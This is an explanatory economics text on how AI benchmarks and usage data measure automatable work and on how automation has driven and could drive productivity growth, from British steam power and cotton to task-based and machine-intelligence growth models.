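Scores depend heavily on which work is in the sample. GPT-5.2 had a success rate of about 71 percent on *GDPval*, where most tasks call for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, but only 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Opus 5.5 similarly scored about 21 percent on the index but 73.5 percent on a test of banking, law and consulting work in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Many of the index's freelance projects involve 3D models, video or sound, which the AI has to produce and check using specialized programs.

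No combination of existing tests covers the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 tests to the tasks in O*NET and found that they covered 924 of 18,797, about 5 percent. Nobody knows whether AI would do better or worse on the rest of the tasks that can be done at a computer.

The measured share also depends on how results are graded, since work that meets two-thirds of the requirements can still be unusable. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI systems the regular work of their own research organization, and the best systems earned 65 percent of the available marks. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six systems met the standard expected of an employee.

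Automated grading is worse for this purpose. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its average matched the human verdicts on older models. The AI judge mostly ranked the models in the right order, but it passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 percent of projects, while human judges passed it on only 6.3 percent. Jones and Tonetti report no comparable check of their language model's ratings against human ones.

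### Success, use and replacement

Records of AI use give different shares again. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts Claude conversations by the O*NET task they resemble. According to the January 2026 edition, in about half of all occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. On the consumer app, people handed a task over to Claude in somewhat under half of conversations, and in most of the rest they worked on it with Claude. The index measures which tasks appear in conversations, not how many of the people who do those tasks for a living have ever used AI for them.

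Suppose an accounting firm writes 100 client reports a month. AI could produce an acceptable draft of 70 of them. The accountants use it for 50, and an accountant checks and signs all 100. The success rate is 70 percent and the rate of use is 50 percent, but every report still takes human labour. By Jones and Tonetti's definition, part of the work might count as automated if they listed drafting and checking as separate tasks, and none of it if they did not.

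Cost can also keep a machine that succeeds at some tasks from replacing people. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount each time and succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the $600 that the average freelancer charged. At a success rate of 41.3 percent and the same budget, each would cost about $360, excluding the cost of checking. A gradual increase in the success rate can therefore make a whole category of work meet the switching condition at once.

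Whether people hand tasks over to AI or use it for help seems to matter for jobs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* found that employment trends across occupations were related to how much people used AI to automate tasks, but not to how much they used it as an assistant. This is a correlation, and other factors may have affected the same occupations. The Remote Labor Index draws its projects from the freelance market, which OpenAI studied with the freelancing platform Upwork. Their *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026) found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work, and that clients set larger budgets for projects involving AI.

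## How much of past growth came from automation

In 1957, Robert Solow calculated that technical change accounted for seven eighths of the growth in American labour productivity (output per unit of labour) between 1909 and 1949. His method, growth accounting, subtracts the contribution of added capital and attributes the rest to total factor productivity (TFP). Crafts and Woltjer (2021) point out in *Growth accounting in economic history* that the share he found was unusually high compared with other countries and periods.

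Economists can isolate one technology by treating its machines as a separate kind of capital:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{income share} \times \text{growth in machines per worker} \;+\; \text{output share} \times \text{growth in the technology's own TFP}$$

A technology's income share is the fraction of national income that the owners of its machines earn. Its output share is the value of what it produces, divided by national income. A new technology starts with tiny shares, so it adds little to national growth even when it spreads and improves quickly.

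### What steam added to British growth

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2004) applied this method to Britain. Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year. But income from steam engines was only 0.4 percent of national income, so the extra engines added about 0.016 percentage points to yearly growth (0.004 × 3.9). Steam power hardly got cheaper in those years, except in Cornwall, where coal was expensive and engineers worked hard to save it.

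For the second term of the formula, Crafts estimated the savings from cheaper steam power. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Saving £3.9 on each of 9.66 million horsepower comes to about £38 million, or 1.84 percent of national income. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year. The table gives the combined contribution of both terms, in percentage points of labour productivity growth per year.

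| Period | Engines in mines and mills | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | | | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

British labour productivity grew by about 0.2 percent a year between 1760 and 1800 and 0.3 percent between 1800 and 1830, and steam accounted for well under a tenth of that growth. Steam contributed most between 1850 and 1870, about a century after James Watt patented his engine. High coal consumption and existing waterwheels had slowed the adoption of steam, and in 1830 waterwheels still supplied as much power as steam engines. Even in 1870, mining and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

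Crafts compared this with computers and communications equipment in the United States, which added 0.68 percentage points a year between 1974 and 1990. In 1987, Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but computers had raised productivity quickly compared with steam. Part of the difference exists because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which nobody has done as thoroughly for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this accounts for a little under 0.2 points, and computers remain ahead of steam at its peak even after subtracting it.

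Steam's contribution could be smaller or larger than these totals. The economic historian Robert Fogel, who studied American railways, argued that the first term of the formula should not count, because investors would otherwise have put their money into something else and earned a normal return. By that standard, steam's peak contribution falls from 0.41 points to 0.21. But Crafts left out benefits to other industries, such as factories gathering in cities once engines could supply smooth power. He thought these benefits came mostly after 1850, so including them would make steam's contribution look even more delayed.

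These figures also measure something different from automation. Steam engines in mills mostly replaced waterwheels, while spinning machines and power looms replaced people. Inventors originally designed all the major textile machines for power sources other than steam, so the gains from those machines appear in the figures for the textile industry.

### A few fast industries in a slow economy

British productivity probably grew more slowly in the early nineteenth century than economic historians once thought. In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the estimates of output downward, and later research has mostly supported their revisions. The table shows Crafts and Woltjer's figures for yearly TFP growth.

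| Period | Older estimate | Current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.32 percent | 0.29 percent |
| 1800–1830 | 1.45 percent | 0.37 percent |
| 1830–1860 | 1.01 percent | 0.71 percent |

The older estimates gave the fast-growing cotton industry far too much weight and corrected for inflation with an unsuitable price index. A separate check uses incomes instead of output, because if an economy produces more from the same inputs, somebody must be earning more. Wages, profits and rents together rose only slowly in this period.

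In the Crafts-Harley view, a few industries advanced quickly while most of the economy changed slowly. Between 1780 and 1860, the modernized industries produced 29 percent of British output but accounted for 65 percent of TFP growth. Their TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, compared with 0.3 percent elsewhere. Cotton textiles alone, where TFP grew by 1.9 percent a year, contributed about a quarter of national TFP growth, or about 0.13 percentage points a year. This was many times what steam added before 1830. Factories also gained from dividing up the work, so only part of this growth came from automation.

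Productivity growth had become faster and more widespread by the early twentieth century. In the United States between 1899 and 1941, the modernized industries supplied only 38 percent of growth in total factor productivity (TFP), and TFP in the rest of the economy grew by 1.0 percent a year.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity without using output figures at all. They used wages and population, which have better records over several centuries. In their simplest model, the daily wage W depends on productivity A and the amount of labour L:

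$$\log W = \text{constant} + \log A - \alpha \log L$$

The number α measures the importance of land. When more people work the same land, each extra worker adds less, so wages fall. Plague halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. By 1630, population and wages had both returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels, which suggests that productivity had not changed. Population and wages then began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth began around 1600, at about 2 percent per decade, and increased to about 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860.

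The later figure, about 0.5 percent a year, is close to the average of Crafts and Woltjer's estimates for 1800 to 1860, but it depends on how the model treats coal. Before steam, most energy came from food, animal feed and firewood, all of which needed land. Coal supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560 and more than nine tenths in 1850. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore let α fall after 1760 and estimate that it dropped from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. They classify the resulting growth as structural change. When they hold α constant, that growth counts as productivity growth, and their estimate of productivity growth in the nineteenth century rises from 5 to 16 percent per decade. Over five decades, productivity would rise by 28 percent at the lower rate and more than double at the higher one.

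### Why American capital seems to have got worse

The same kind of choice affects estimates for the United States since 1950. Jones and Tonetti calculate that in private business, the productivity of labour, A, grew by 2.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, while the productivity of capital, B, fell by 1.0 percent a year. They choose B so that the two growth rates, weighted by income shares, add up to measured TFP growth. Using unrounded figures,

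$$0.35 \times (-1.0) + 0.65 \times 2.3 \approx 1.2 \text{ percent a year}$$

Taken literally, Jones and Tonetti's result means that a unit of capital in 2023 was less than half as productive as one in 1950. The result hardly depends on σ as long as income shares are stable, and the economist Alwyn Young had already found the same pattern in other American data.

In the task model, B also falls when the same machines have to cover more tasks, so it fell over those 73 years even though machines did not become less productive at the tasks they did. This effect can be large. In 2000, by Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines did 72 percent of tasks but accounted for only 33 percent of income, so the average task done by people cost about five times as much as the average automated task. If firms automate a task when machines and people cost the same, a typical newly automated task needs about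 five times as much capital as one that machines already do, which leaves less capital for the rest.

The fall in B does not prove that automation was rapid, because resources going to the wrong firms could also have lowered B. But this misallocation should have lowered A as well, and A rose quickly.

### How much is left for better workers

The next step is to ask how much of the growth in A came from people getting better at their tasks. A can grow because people improve at their tasks, because of other sources such as better products, or because automation lets workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate the smallest gain that concentration could have produced and subtract it. The automation rate was 1.7 percent a year, according to the language model they used to rate tasks. With σ at 0.3, concentration multiplies this rate by 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43:

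$$2.3 - 1.43 \times 1.7 \approx -0.1 \text{ percent a year}$$

This is the most that better workers and all other sources together can have added. Since TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, improvements in machines must account for the rest. Machines received only 35 percent of income, so they must have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did:

$$\frac{1.2 - (-0.1)}{0.35} \approx 3.6$$

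(The calculation again uses unrounded figures.)

The near-zero result for people excludes gains from education, which makes it more plausible than it sounds. It compares how well equally educated people work without a computer today and in 1950. Jones and Tonetti doubt that today's graduates write much better essays unaided than graduates did then.

The bound relies on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that newly automated tasks use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people still do. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. People are slow at long calculations, so calculations used a lot of labour and were worth automating early. Walking and handling objects come easily to people but are difficult for machines.

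The historical evidence for this assumption is mixed. Spinning accounted for almost half of the labour in a pound of cotton yarn, and machines took it over early. Picking cotton also required a lot of labour, but practical picking machines arrived only after the Second World War. The assumption is about the average, so a few exceptions do not refute it.

If newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average remaining task, the gain from concentration would be half as large, just as if the automation rate were half as high. Jones and Tonetti find that at this lower rate, better workers and other sources could have added as much as 1.1 percent a year, nearly all of TFP growth, and that machines need only have improved 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people.

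### An economy with automation frozen in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then ask how much TFP growth the United States would have lost if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. In this counterfactual, machines and people improve at each task as fast as they actually did, but the division of tasks between them stays as it was in 1950.

Machines would have become much better at a third of the tasks, while people continued to do the other two thirds. Because σ is below one, spending would have shifted away from the cheap, plentiful work of the machines. The capital share would have fallen to almost zero by 2023, whereas it actually rose to 42 percent. The lost growth in each year is

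$$\text{lost growth} = (\text{actual capital share} - \text{frozen capital share}) \times \text{lead of machines over people}$$

In this calculation, machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Without automation, annual TFP growth would have been lower by an average of at least 1.0 percentage point, or 87 percent of actual TFP growth. TFP would have risen by no more than about 12 percent over 73 years, whereas it actually more than doubled.

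The table compares industries in a hypothetical where automation stops in 1950 for agriculture and in 1987 for the last four, when their data begin. The lost growth therefore has less time to accumulate in those four.

| Sector | TFP growth per year | Better workers and other sources, at most | Share of TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2 percent | −0.1 percent | 87 percent |
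| Agriculture | 3.3 percent | 1.5 percent | 28 percent |
| Computers | 12.8 percent | 9.0 percent | 20 percent |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7 percent | −0.5 percent | 57 percent |
| Retail trade | 1.7 percent | 0.2 percent | 50 percent |
| Software | 1.8 percent | 0.0 percent | 50 percent |

Agriculture would have lost relatively little growth if automation had been frozen, even though machines took over much of its work. Its capital share was so high that 13 percent of farm income would still have gone to capital in 2021. Machines also had their smallest advantage over people in agriculture, and more of the growth there could have come from other sources, such as better seed.

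The results are sensitive to σ. At 0.1, the loss for private business is at least 57 percent. At 0.5 it is 134 percent, so TFP would have fallen without further automation. That is hard to believe, because people and all other sources of productivity would have had to get worse by almost 1 percent a year. Either σ is lower than 0.5 or the measured automation rate is too high.

Jones and Tonetti don't report how much growth would be lost if the automation rate were half as high, but their formula sets a minimum. If machines improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, the loss could be as small as about 3 percent of TFP growth. The claim that automation produced most of American productivity growth therefore depends on the measured automation rate being roughly right.

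The counterfactual also holds the pace of invention fixed. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that inventors who could not automate anything new would presumably have changed direction. They might have designed better tools for people, which would have made the true loss smaller.

### When the answer is zero

Jones and Tonetti's other answer is zero, because a firm that automates a task just when the machine costs the same as doing it by hand saves nothing by switching. Suppose the task costs 100 dollars either way in 1950. If the machine then improves by 3.6 percent a year while the cost by hand stays the same, the task costs about 7 dollars by machine in 2023. The 93-dollar saving comes from the machine's improvement after the switch.

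A researcher who counts only the switch credits the 93 dollars to better machines, while one who asks what would have happened without the switch credits the whole amount to automation. Both agree about what happened to costs. The second answer is the useful one for deciding whether to allow or delay automation, because it describes what the firm would give up.

The zero also depends on smooth switching. In the model's simple case, machines may already be much cheaper than people when they first become able to do a task. Under that case, the same American data imply that the switches themselves supply about 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points of TFP growth, and that machines improve by less than 1 percent a year. This may help explain why Benjamin Jones and Liu found little improvement in manufacturing machines since 1960. Automation accounts for most of the growth in both cases, but with smooth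 switching the gain builds up over decades instead of arriving at the switch.

### Machines and the move out of farming

A different test is whether better machines can explain which sectors people work in. Caunedo and Keller (2023), in *Capital Embodied Structural Change*, studied the movement of American workers from farming into services between 1948 and 2020. They measured the progress of machines by how fast the quality-adjusted price of new equipment fell relative to that of consumer goods. It fell about 1.5 percent a year for farm equipment and more than 4 percent a year for the equipment service businesses bought, which included more computers.

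They then removed all other technological progress from their model, leaving only cheaper and better machines. The model still produced all of the movement of workers out of farming, but only 27 percent of the movement into services.

Only part of this came from farm equipment, which improved the slowest. Cheaper machines in manufacturing alone produced two thirds of the movement of workers between sectors. But machines explain the movement out of farming much better than the movement into services. This is partly because farming already used a lot of capital, so cheaper equipment lowered its costs considerably, and partly because farms could easily replace workers with machines. When Caunedo and Keller prevented the capital share from responding to cheaper machines, machines explained only 60 percent of the movement out of farming. That response is the part of their model closest to automation,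 because it comes from firms choosing between labour-intensive and capital-intensive methods.

This is compatible with the 28 percent that Jones and Tonetti find for agriculture, because their figure concerns TFP. When a tractor becomes cheaper and a farmer buys one, national accounts record more capital, which TFP leaves out. A farm can therefore replace most of its workers with machines while a large part of its TFP growth comes from other sources.

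Caunedo and Keller's estimates are also less certain than a single percentage suggests. In slides from 2023, Caunedo attributes 35 to 90 percent of the movement out of farming to machines, and 10 to 25 percent of the movement into services. In both versions, machines account for much more of the movement out of farming than of the movement into services.

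## Why more automation can speed up growth or leave it steady

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Over that time Americans adopted electric motors, combustion engines, transistors and the internet, and machines took over one task after another. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet Conversable Economist (2026) notes that growth has stayed near 2 percent. Task-based models can explain why growth stayed steady even as machines did more of the work each decade, but they also imply that automation could speed it up.

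### Growth as a weighted average

With smooth switching and no other sources of growth, Jones and Tonetti's formula for growth in total factor productivity (TFP) reduces to a weighted average of how fast machines and people improve at their tasks:

$$g_{TFP} = s_K\,g_k + (1-s_K)\,g_\ell$$

The machines' weight, s<sub>K</sub>, is the capital share, which in this model equals the share of all costs that firms spend on machine tasks.

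Suppose machines improve by 4 percent a year and people by 0.5 percent, close to the rates Jones and Tonetti use for American business. The table shows what happens as the machines' weight rises.

| Machines' weight | TFP growth | Long-run growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | 1.7 percent | 2.7 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.3 percent | 4.5 percent |
| 65 percent | 2.8 percent | 7.9 percent |
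| 80 percent | 3.3 percent | 16.5 percent |

Each step adds about half a percentage point to TFP growth. Output per person grows faster than TFP because some of the extra output goes into building more machines. The last column shows the growth rate the economy would approach if the machines' weight stayed at that level, calculated as in Zeira's model by dividing unrounded TFP growth by one minus that weight. This rate rises steeply because investment can increase the number of machines but not the number of people, and people's weight falls at each step.

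### Cheap work loses weight

The machines' weight need not rise when they do more tasks. If tasks are complements, firms spend a smaller share of their budgets on work that becomes cheaper. In the example, if wages and machine rents stay the same, machine work becomes about 3.5 percent a year cheaper relative to human work. With σ at 0.3, spending on machine tasks then falls by about 2.5 percent a year relative to spending on human tasks.

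If firms automated nothing further, the machines' weight would fall from 35 percent to 21 percent after 30 years and 11 percent after 60. TFP growth would slow from 1.7 percent to 1.2 and then 0.9 percent. Rising wages would speed up the decline by making human tasks more expensive.

New automation, by contrast, raises the weight of automated tasks, because each task that moves to machines adds its share of costs to theirs. To hold the weight at 35 percent, firms would have to automate tasks that make up about 0.6 percent of all costs each year, or just under 1 percent of the work people still do. The weight and the growth rate both rise if firms automate faster than this and fall if they automate more slowly.

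The two forces nearly cancelled in the United States between 1950 and 2000. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, the automated share more than doubled over that period, while the capital share fell from 35 to 33 percent.

The capital share then rose to 42 percent by 2023. At the rates in the example, this should have added about 0.3 percentage points to TFP growth. But *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports that American labour productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year between 1947 and 2007 and has grown by only 1.6 percent a year since. Perhaps machines or people have been improving more slowly. Some of the extra capital income may also have been profit from weak competition, which Jones and Tonetti's method assumes does not exist. In that case, the machines' true weight rose by less than the capital share did.

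### Steady growth while automation continues

Aghion and colleagues constructed a case in which automation never stops and growth settles at a constant rate. Each year machines take over the same fraction of the tasks people still do, and neither machines nor people get better at any task. All growth comes from a fixed workforce concentrating on fewer and fewer tasks.

Suppose 100 workers do 100 tasks, one on each. When half the tasks have gone to machines, each remaining task has two workers, and after another halving each has four. The number of workers per task grows exponentially, so output can as well. In the long run it grows at the rate

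$$g = \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

where x is the automation rate. With σ at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.4 percent a year gives growth of 2 percent. The human share of tasks halves about every 50 years, and output per person rises 2.7-fold each time. Machines take over 50 of the original 100 tasks in the first half-century, 25 in the next and about 12 in the one after that, but growth is the same in all three.

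In one simulation, the capital share starts at zero and levels off at about a third, even though machines eventually do nearly all tasks. This requires enough investment to supply machines for the growing list of automated tasks. If tasks are automated faster than investment can supply the machines, the capital share can approach 100 percent, and growth then depends on how fast the economy can build machines.

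The American record partly fits this case. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the automation rate has been roughly constant since 1950. But machines have also improved at the tasks they already did, from early tractors to satellite-steered ones, for example. Aghion and colleagues regard the omission of such improvement as a shortcoming.

Exactly steady growth is much harder to obtain when machines also improve, because their improvement must offset the loss from spreading capital over more tasks. If 1.4 percent of the remaining tasks are automated each year and σ is 0.3, machines would have to improve by 2 percent a year when half of all tasks are automated, but by only 0.5 percent a year when 80 percent are. Aghion and colleagues thought it unlikely that machine improvement would match the required rate, though they pointed to a related model in which people's optimal choices produce something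 similar.

Benjamin Jones and Liu extended this idea by letting the productivity of machines grow and differ between tasks. As Jones and Tonetti describe the result, better machines and wider automation can offset each other's effects on the capital share, so growth can be steady even when automation is far from complete. In the full model, the pace of automation comes from innovation instead of being assumed.

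But a stable capital share does not guarantee steady growth. In another simulation by Aghion and colleagues, general technology improves by 2 percent a year and automation proceeds just fast enough to keep the capital share constant. Growth rises faster and faster for 150 years, until they switch automation off. A third simulation alternates 30 years of automation with 30-year pauses, and produces a period of high capital share and slow growth that looks a little like the recent United States. The model can produce so many different histories that reproducing steady growth is only weak evidence that it explains the American record.

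### A faster pace of automation

When the capital share is stable, output per person grows at the rate

$$g = g_Z + g_\ell + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

where g<sub>Z</sub> is growth from other sources and g<sub>ℓ</sub> is the rate at which people improve. With Jones and Tonetti's estimates of −0.1 percent a year for these two terms together and 1.7 percent for the automation rate, growth is 2.3 percent. At the computer and electronics industry's automation rate of 4.2 percent, it would be 5.9 percent.

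Growth in this formula depends on the pace of automation, not on how much work machines already do. Suppose AI took over an extra 10 percent of the remaining human tasks within five years, and the automation rate then returned to 1.7 percent. Output would end up about 16 percent higher than otherwise, but growth would return to 2.3 percent. Growth can keep accelerating only if the automation rate keeps rising.

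### When machines do every task

If machines did every task, including building more machines, no human weak links would remain, and doubling the number of machines would double output. Economists call this an AK model, after the formula for output, in which K is capital and A is its productivity (B in Jones and Tonetti's notation). Aghion and colleagues give its growth rate, which in that notation is

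$$g_Y = g_B + sB - \delta$$

Here, s is the share of output invested, B is the yearly output of one unit of machines, and δ is the fraction of machines that wear out each year.

Suppose machines worth 100 units of output produce 40 units a year. If the economy invests 20 percent of that output, it adds 8 units of machines, and if 5 percent of existing machines wear out, the stock grows by 3 percent. If machines also become 4 percent more productive each year, output grows by 7 percent at first. Growth then speeds up because the productivity of machines doubles about every 17.5 years, so investing the same share of output adds a larger percentage to the stock each year.

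| Years since full automation | Yearly output per 100 of machines | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 7 percent |
| 17.5 | 80 | 15 percent |
| 35 | 160 | 31 percent |
| 52.5 | 320 | 63 percent |

Growth could accelerate sooner if the economy invested more. At an investment share of 50 percent, growth would start at 19 percent. The formula omits land and raw materials, which Conversable Economist lists among the things AI cannot create. If production needs them in fixed proportions, they become weak links even after every human task has been automated.

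In the AK model, growth rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues show that output can become infinite at a finite date if machines also do all the research. More output can then be used to build more machines, which produce more ideas, and those ideas raise the output of every machine.

A simplified version assumes that each doubling of technology also doubles its growth rate. If technology starts out growing at 2.5 percent a year, the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes ten and the one after that takes five. Infinitely many doublings fit within the first 40 years. No real economy could produce an infinite amount, so the result is best read as a prediction that growth would keep rising until something outside the model stopped it.

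If σ were one, such an explosion could happen with only part of production and research automated. With σ below one, the research tasks people still do limit the output of ideas. Automating a few more research tasks once would bring extra ideas for a while, but it would not permanently raise growth unless ideas build on one another very strongly. Continuing to automate research would raise growth, because the same number of researchers would concentrate on fewer tasks. How much growth this can add depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

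### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

The economist Robin Hanson combined several of these mechanisms with the falling price of computers. *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998) announced a first version, which implied that growth could rise tenfold or more. In the full model, presented in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, ordinary computers are tools that make human labour more valuable, but once computers are cheap enough, some of them replace people.

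Output depends on labour, computers and all other capital, combined in a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. These sum to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output, which Hanson chose to keep the estimates cautious. The human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent, while computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35 percent a year. Steady growth is then

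$$g = \frac{1 + 1.5\,\alpha + 34.7\,\gamma}{1 - 0.5 - \gamma}\ \text{percent}$$

where α is the exponent on human labour and γ is the exponent on everything computers do. Before computers replace people, α is 0.25 and γ is 0.02, which gives growth of 4.3 percent a year. Afterwards α is zero and γ is 0.27, and growth is 45 percent. Output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If people prefer some services from other people, so that α falls only to 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

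Growth rises because the fastest-improving technology has a much larger weight, and because the economy can build machine workers as fast as it needs them. Human wages first rise with output, but after the transition they can fall as fast as computer prices. People who own capital may still become richer.

Hanson also modeled computers taking over one type of job at a time. Suppose people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If the price of computers halved every two years and output per person grew by 22 percent a year, computers could go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three quarters in four years.

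In another variant, technology improves with production experience. Lowering α from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 there is no steady growth rate. This economy was already close to explosive growth before computers replaced anyone, so the variant is little help in estimating how much automation a real economy would need to reach it.

The estimates are less conservative than Hanson intended because all these versions set σ to one, which keeps computers' share of total costs constant however cheap they become. With σ at 0.3, spending on a job that computers had taken over would fall by roughly a fifth every year relative to spending on human jobs. The share of American income paid to computers has fallen since 2000. Hanson also cited an extrapolation of past growth in which the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025,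 with large uncertainty. In 2026 it was still growing at about 3 percent a year.

### Did new technology only keep growth from falling?

Steady growth has a more pessimistic interpretation. In a February 2026 talk, Jones suggested that inventions such as electricity and semiconductors may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may simply maintain 2 percent growth for a while longer.

If Jones and Tonetti's automation rate is roughly right, this fits their estimate that most American TFP growth since 1950 depended on further automation. Growth before 1950 also suggests that automation replaced another, fading source of growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950. Even if machines had taken over all of those tasks after 1870, the automation rate would have averaged only 0.5 percent a year, enough for about 0.7 percentage points of annual growth with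 σ at 0.3. Incomes still grew by 2 percent a year, so unless the 1950 estimate is wrong, most of the growth must have come from something else, such as better schooling or new products.

But Syverson (2026) notes that earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning those with uses across the whole economy, sped up productivity growth. A 150-year trend line hides such periods. ITIF prefers a theory of long waves, in which growth rises as a major technology spreads and falls once its uses run out. That could explain the slowdown after 2007. A model based on the automation rate does not easily explain it, because Jones and Tonetti's estimate of that rate hardly changed.

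The 150-year record also begins after an earlier acceleration, in which British TFP growth more than doubled between the late eighteenth century and the mid-nineteenth as machines spread through industry. Even if automation since 1870 has only offset a decline in other sources of growth, faster automation would more than offset it. The pessimistic interpretation therefore implies 2 percent growth in the future only if AI takes over tasks at about the same pace as earlier machines did.

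## How tasks that resist automation hold growth back

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning the fibre into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. During the Industrial Revolution, each step in turn limited how much cloth Britain could make.

Spinning was the first bottleneck. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, attribute this to better handlooms, which raised demand for yarn in the early eighteenth century and encouraged inventors to work on spinning machines. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, gives more weight to the growing wool trade, which employed the same women to spin.

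Machines then made yarn abundant. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took 2,000 hours of labour on the mule that Samuel Crompton introduced around 1780, but only 300 hours on the power-assisted mules of about 1795. Weaving did not speed up to match. By Allen's figures, a good handloom weaver making a standard printing cloth used about 490 pounds of yarn a year, so every extra 490 pounds required another weaver. The number of weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Many were former spinners, since weaving was easy to learn and people could do it at home. In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about 70 percent of a building labourer's wage, but for roughly 20 years from the late 1790s weavers earned much more than labourers.

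Allen argues that this high pay led to the power loom, because it made even a crude machine worth using. Between about 1815 and 1845, the share of cotton cloth woven on power looms rose from 5 to 95 percent. One power loom could produce more cloth than 10 to 20 handweavers, according to Knowable Magazine, and the looms created few new factory jobs. The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By 1821 he had changed his mind, probably because of what was happening to the weavers.

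### Cost disease and O-rings

The economist William Baumol described a similar pattern in the 1960s, now called Baumol's cost disease. Performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because otherwise they would leave for industries where productivity has grown. Work that does not get more productive therefore becomes more expensive and takes up a growing share of workers and spending.

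To see the effect on growth, suppose a workshop has 100 workers. Each piece of cloth at first takes one day of a worker's time to spin and another to weave. Extra work on one step can't replace work on the other, so the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is zero. Only spinning gets faster, and workers move between the two steps as needed.

| Speed of spinning | Spinners | Weavers | Pieces of cloth a day | Gain from the last doubling |
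|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50 | 50 | |
| 2 times | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33 percent |
| 4 times | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 percent |
| 8 times | 11 | 89 | 89 | 11 percent |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100 | 100 | |

If spinning productivity doubles every ten years, output growth slows from 2.9 to 1.8 to 1.1 percent a year over successive decades. Output cannot exceed 100 pieces a day unless weaving improves too.

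The term "weak links" comes from a related idea about quality. The economist Michael Kremer named a 1993 model after the O-rings on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which were rubber seals between sections of its booster rockets. The shuttle exploded in 1986 after record cold made the O-rings in one booster too brittle to hold. In his model, a product is worth something only if every step in making it succeeds. If nine steps never fail and the tenth fails half the time, half of the products are worthless, and further work on the first nine cannot help. Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to quantities, so that too little of one task limits output.

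### Unlimited output of some tasks

Jones and Tonetti calculate the most an economy could gain if machines did some tasks without limit. They divide all tasks into two groups, so that total output Y depends on the amount of each:

$$Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = a\,Y_\infty^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + b\,Y_0^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Y<sub>∞</sub> is the output of the tasks that will become unlimited, Y<sub>0</sub> is the output of the rest, and a and b are weights. In competitive markets, each term's fraction of the sum equals that group's share of all costs. The first group's term therefore starts as a fraction s of the sum, where s is that group's cost share, and the second group's term starts as 1 − s.

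When σ is below one, the exponent is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as Y<sub>∞</sub> grows. The sum falls to 1 − s of its original value. Solving for output gives

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

At σ = 0.5 the outer exponent is one, and the formula works like travel time. If one hour of a three-hour journey is spent on a train, and the train becomes instantaneous, the journey takes two hours and the average speed rises by half. The average speed can then rise further only if the other two hours are shortened.

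The table applies the formula to several cost shares.

| Tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2 percent of costs | up 0.9 percent | up 2 percent | up 6 percent |
| Cognitive work, a third of costs | up 19 percent | up 50 percent | 3.4 times |
| Half of all costs | up 35 percent | 2 times | 8 times |
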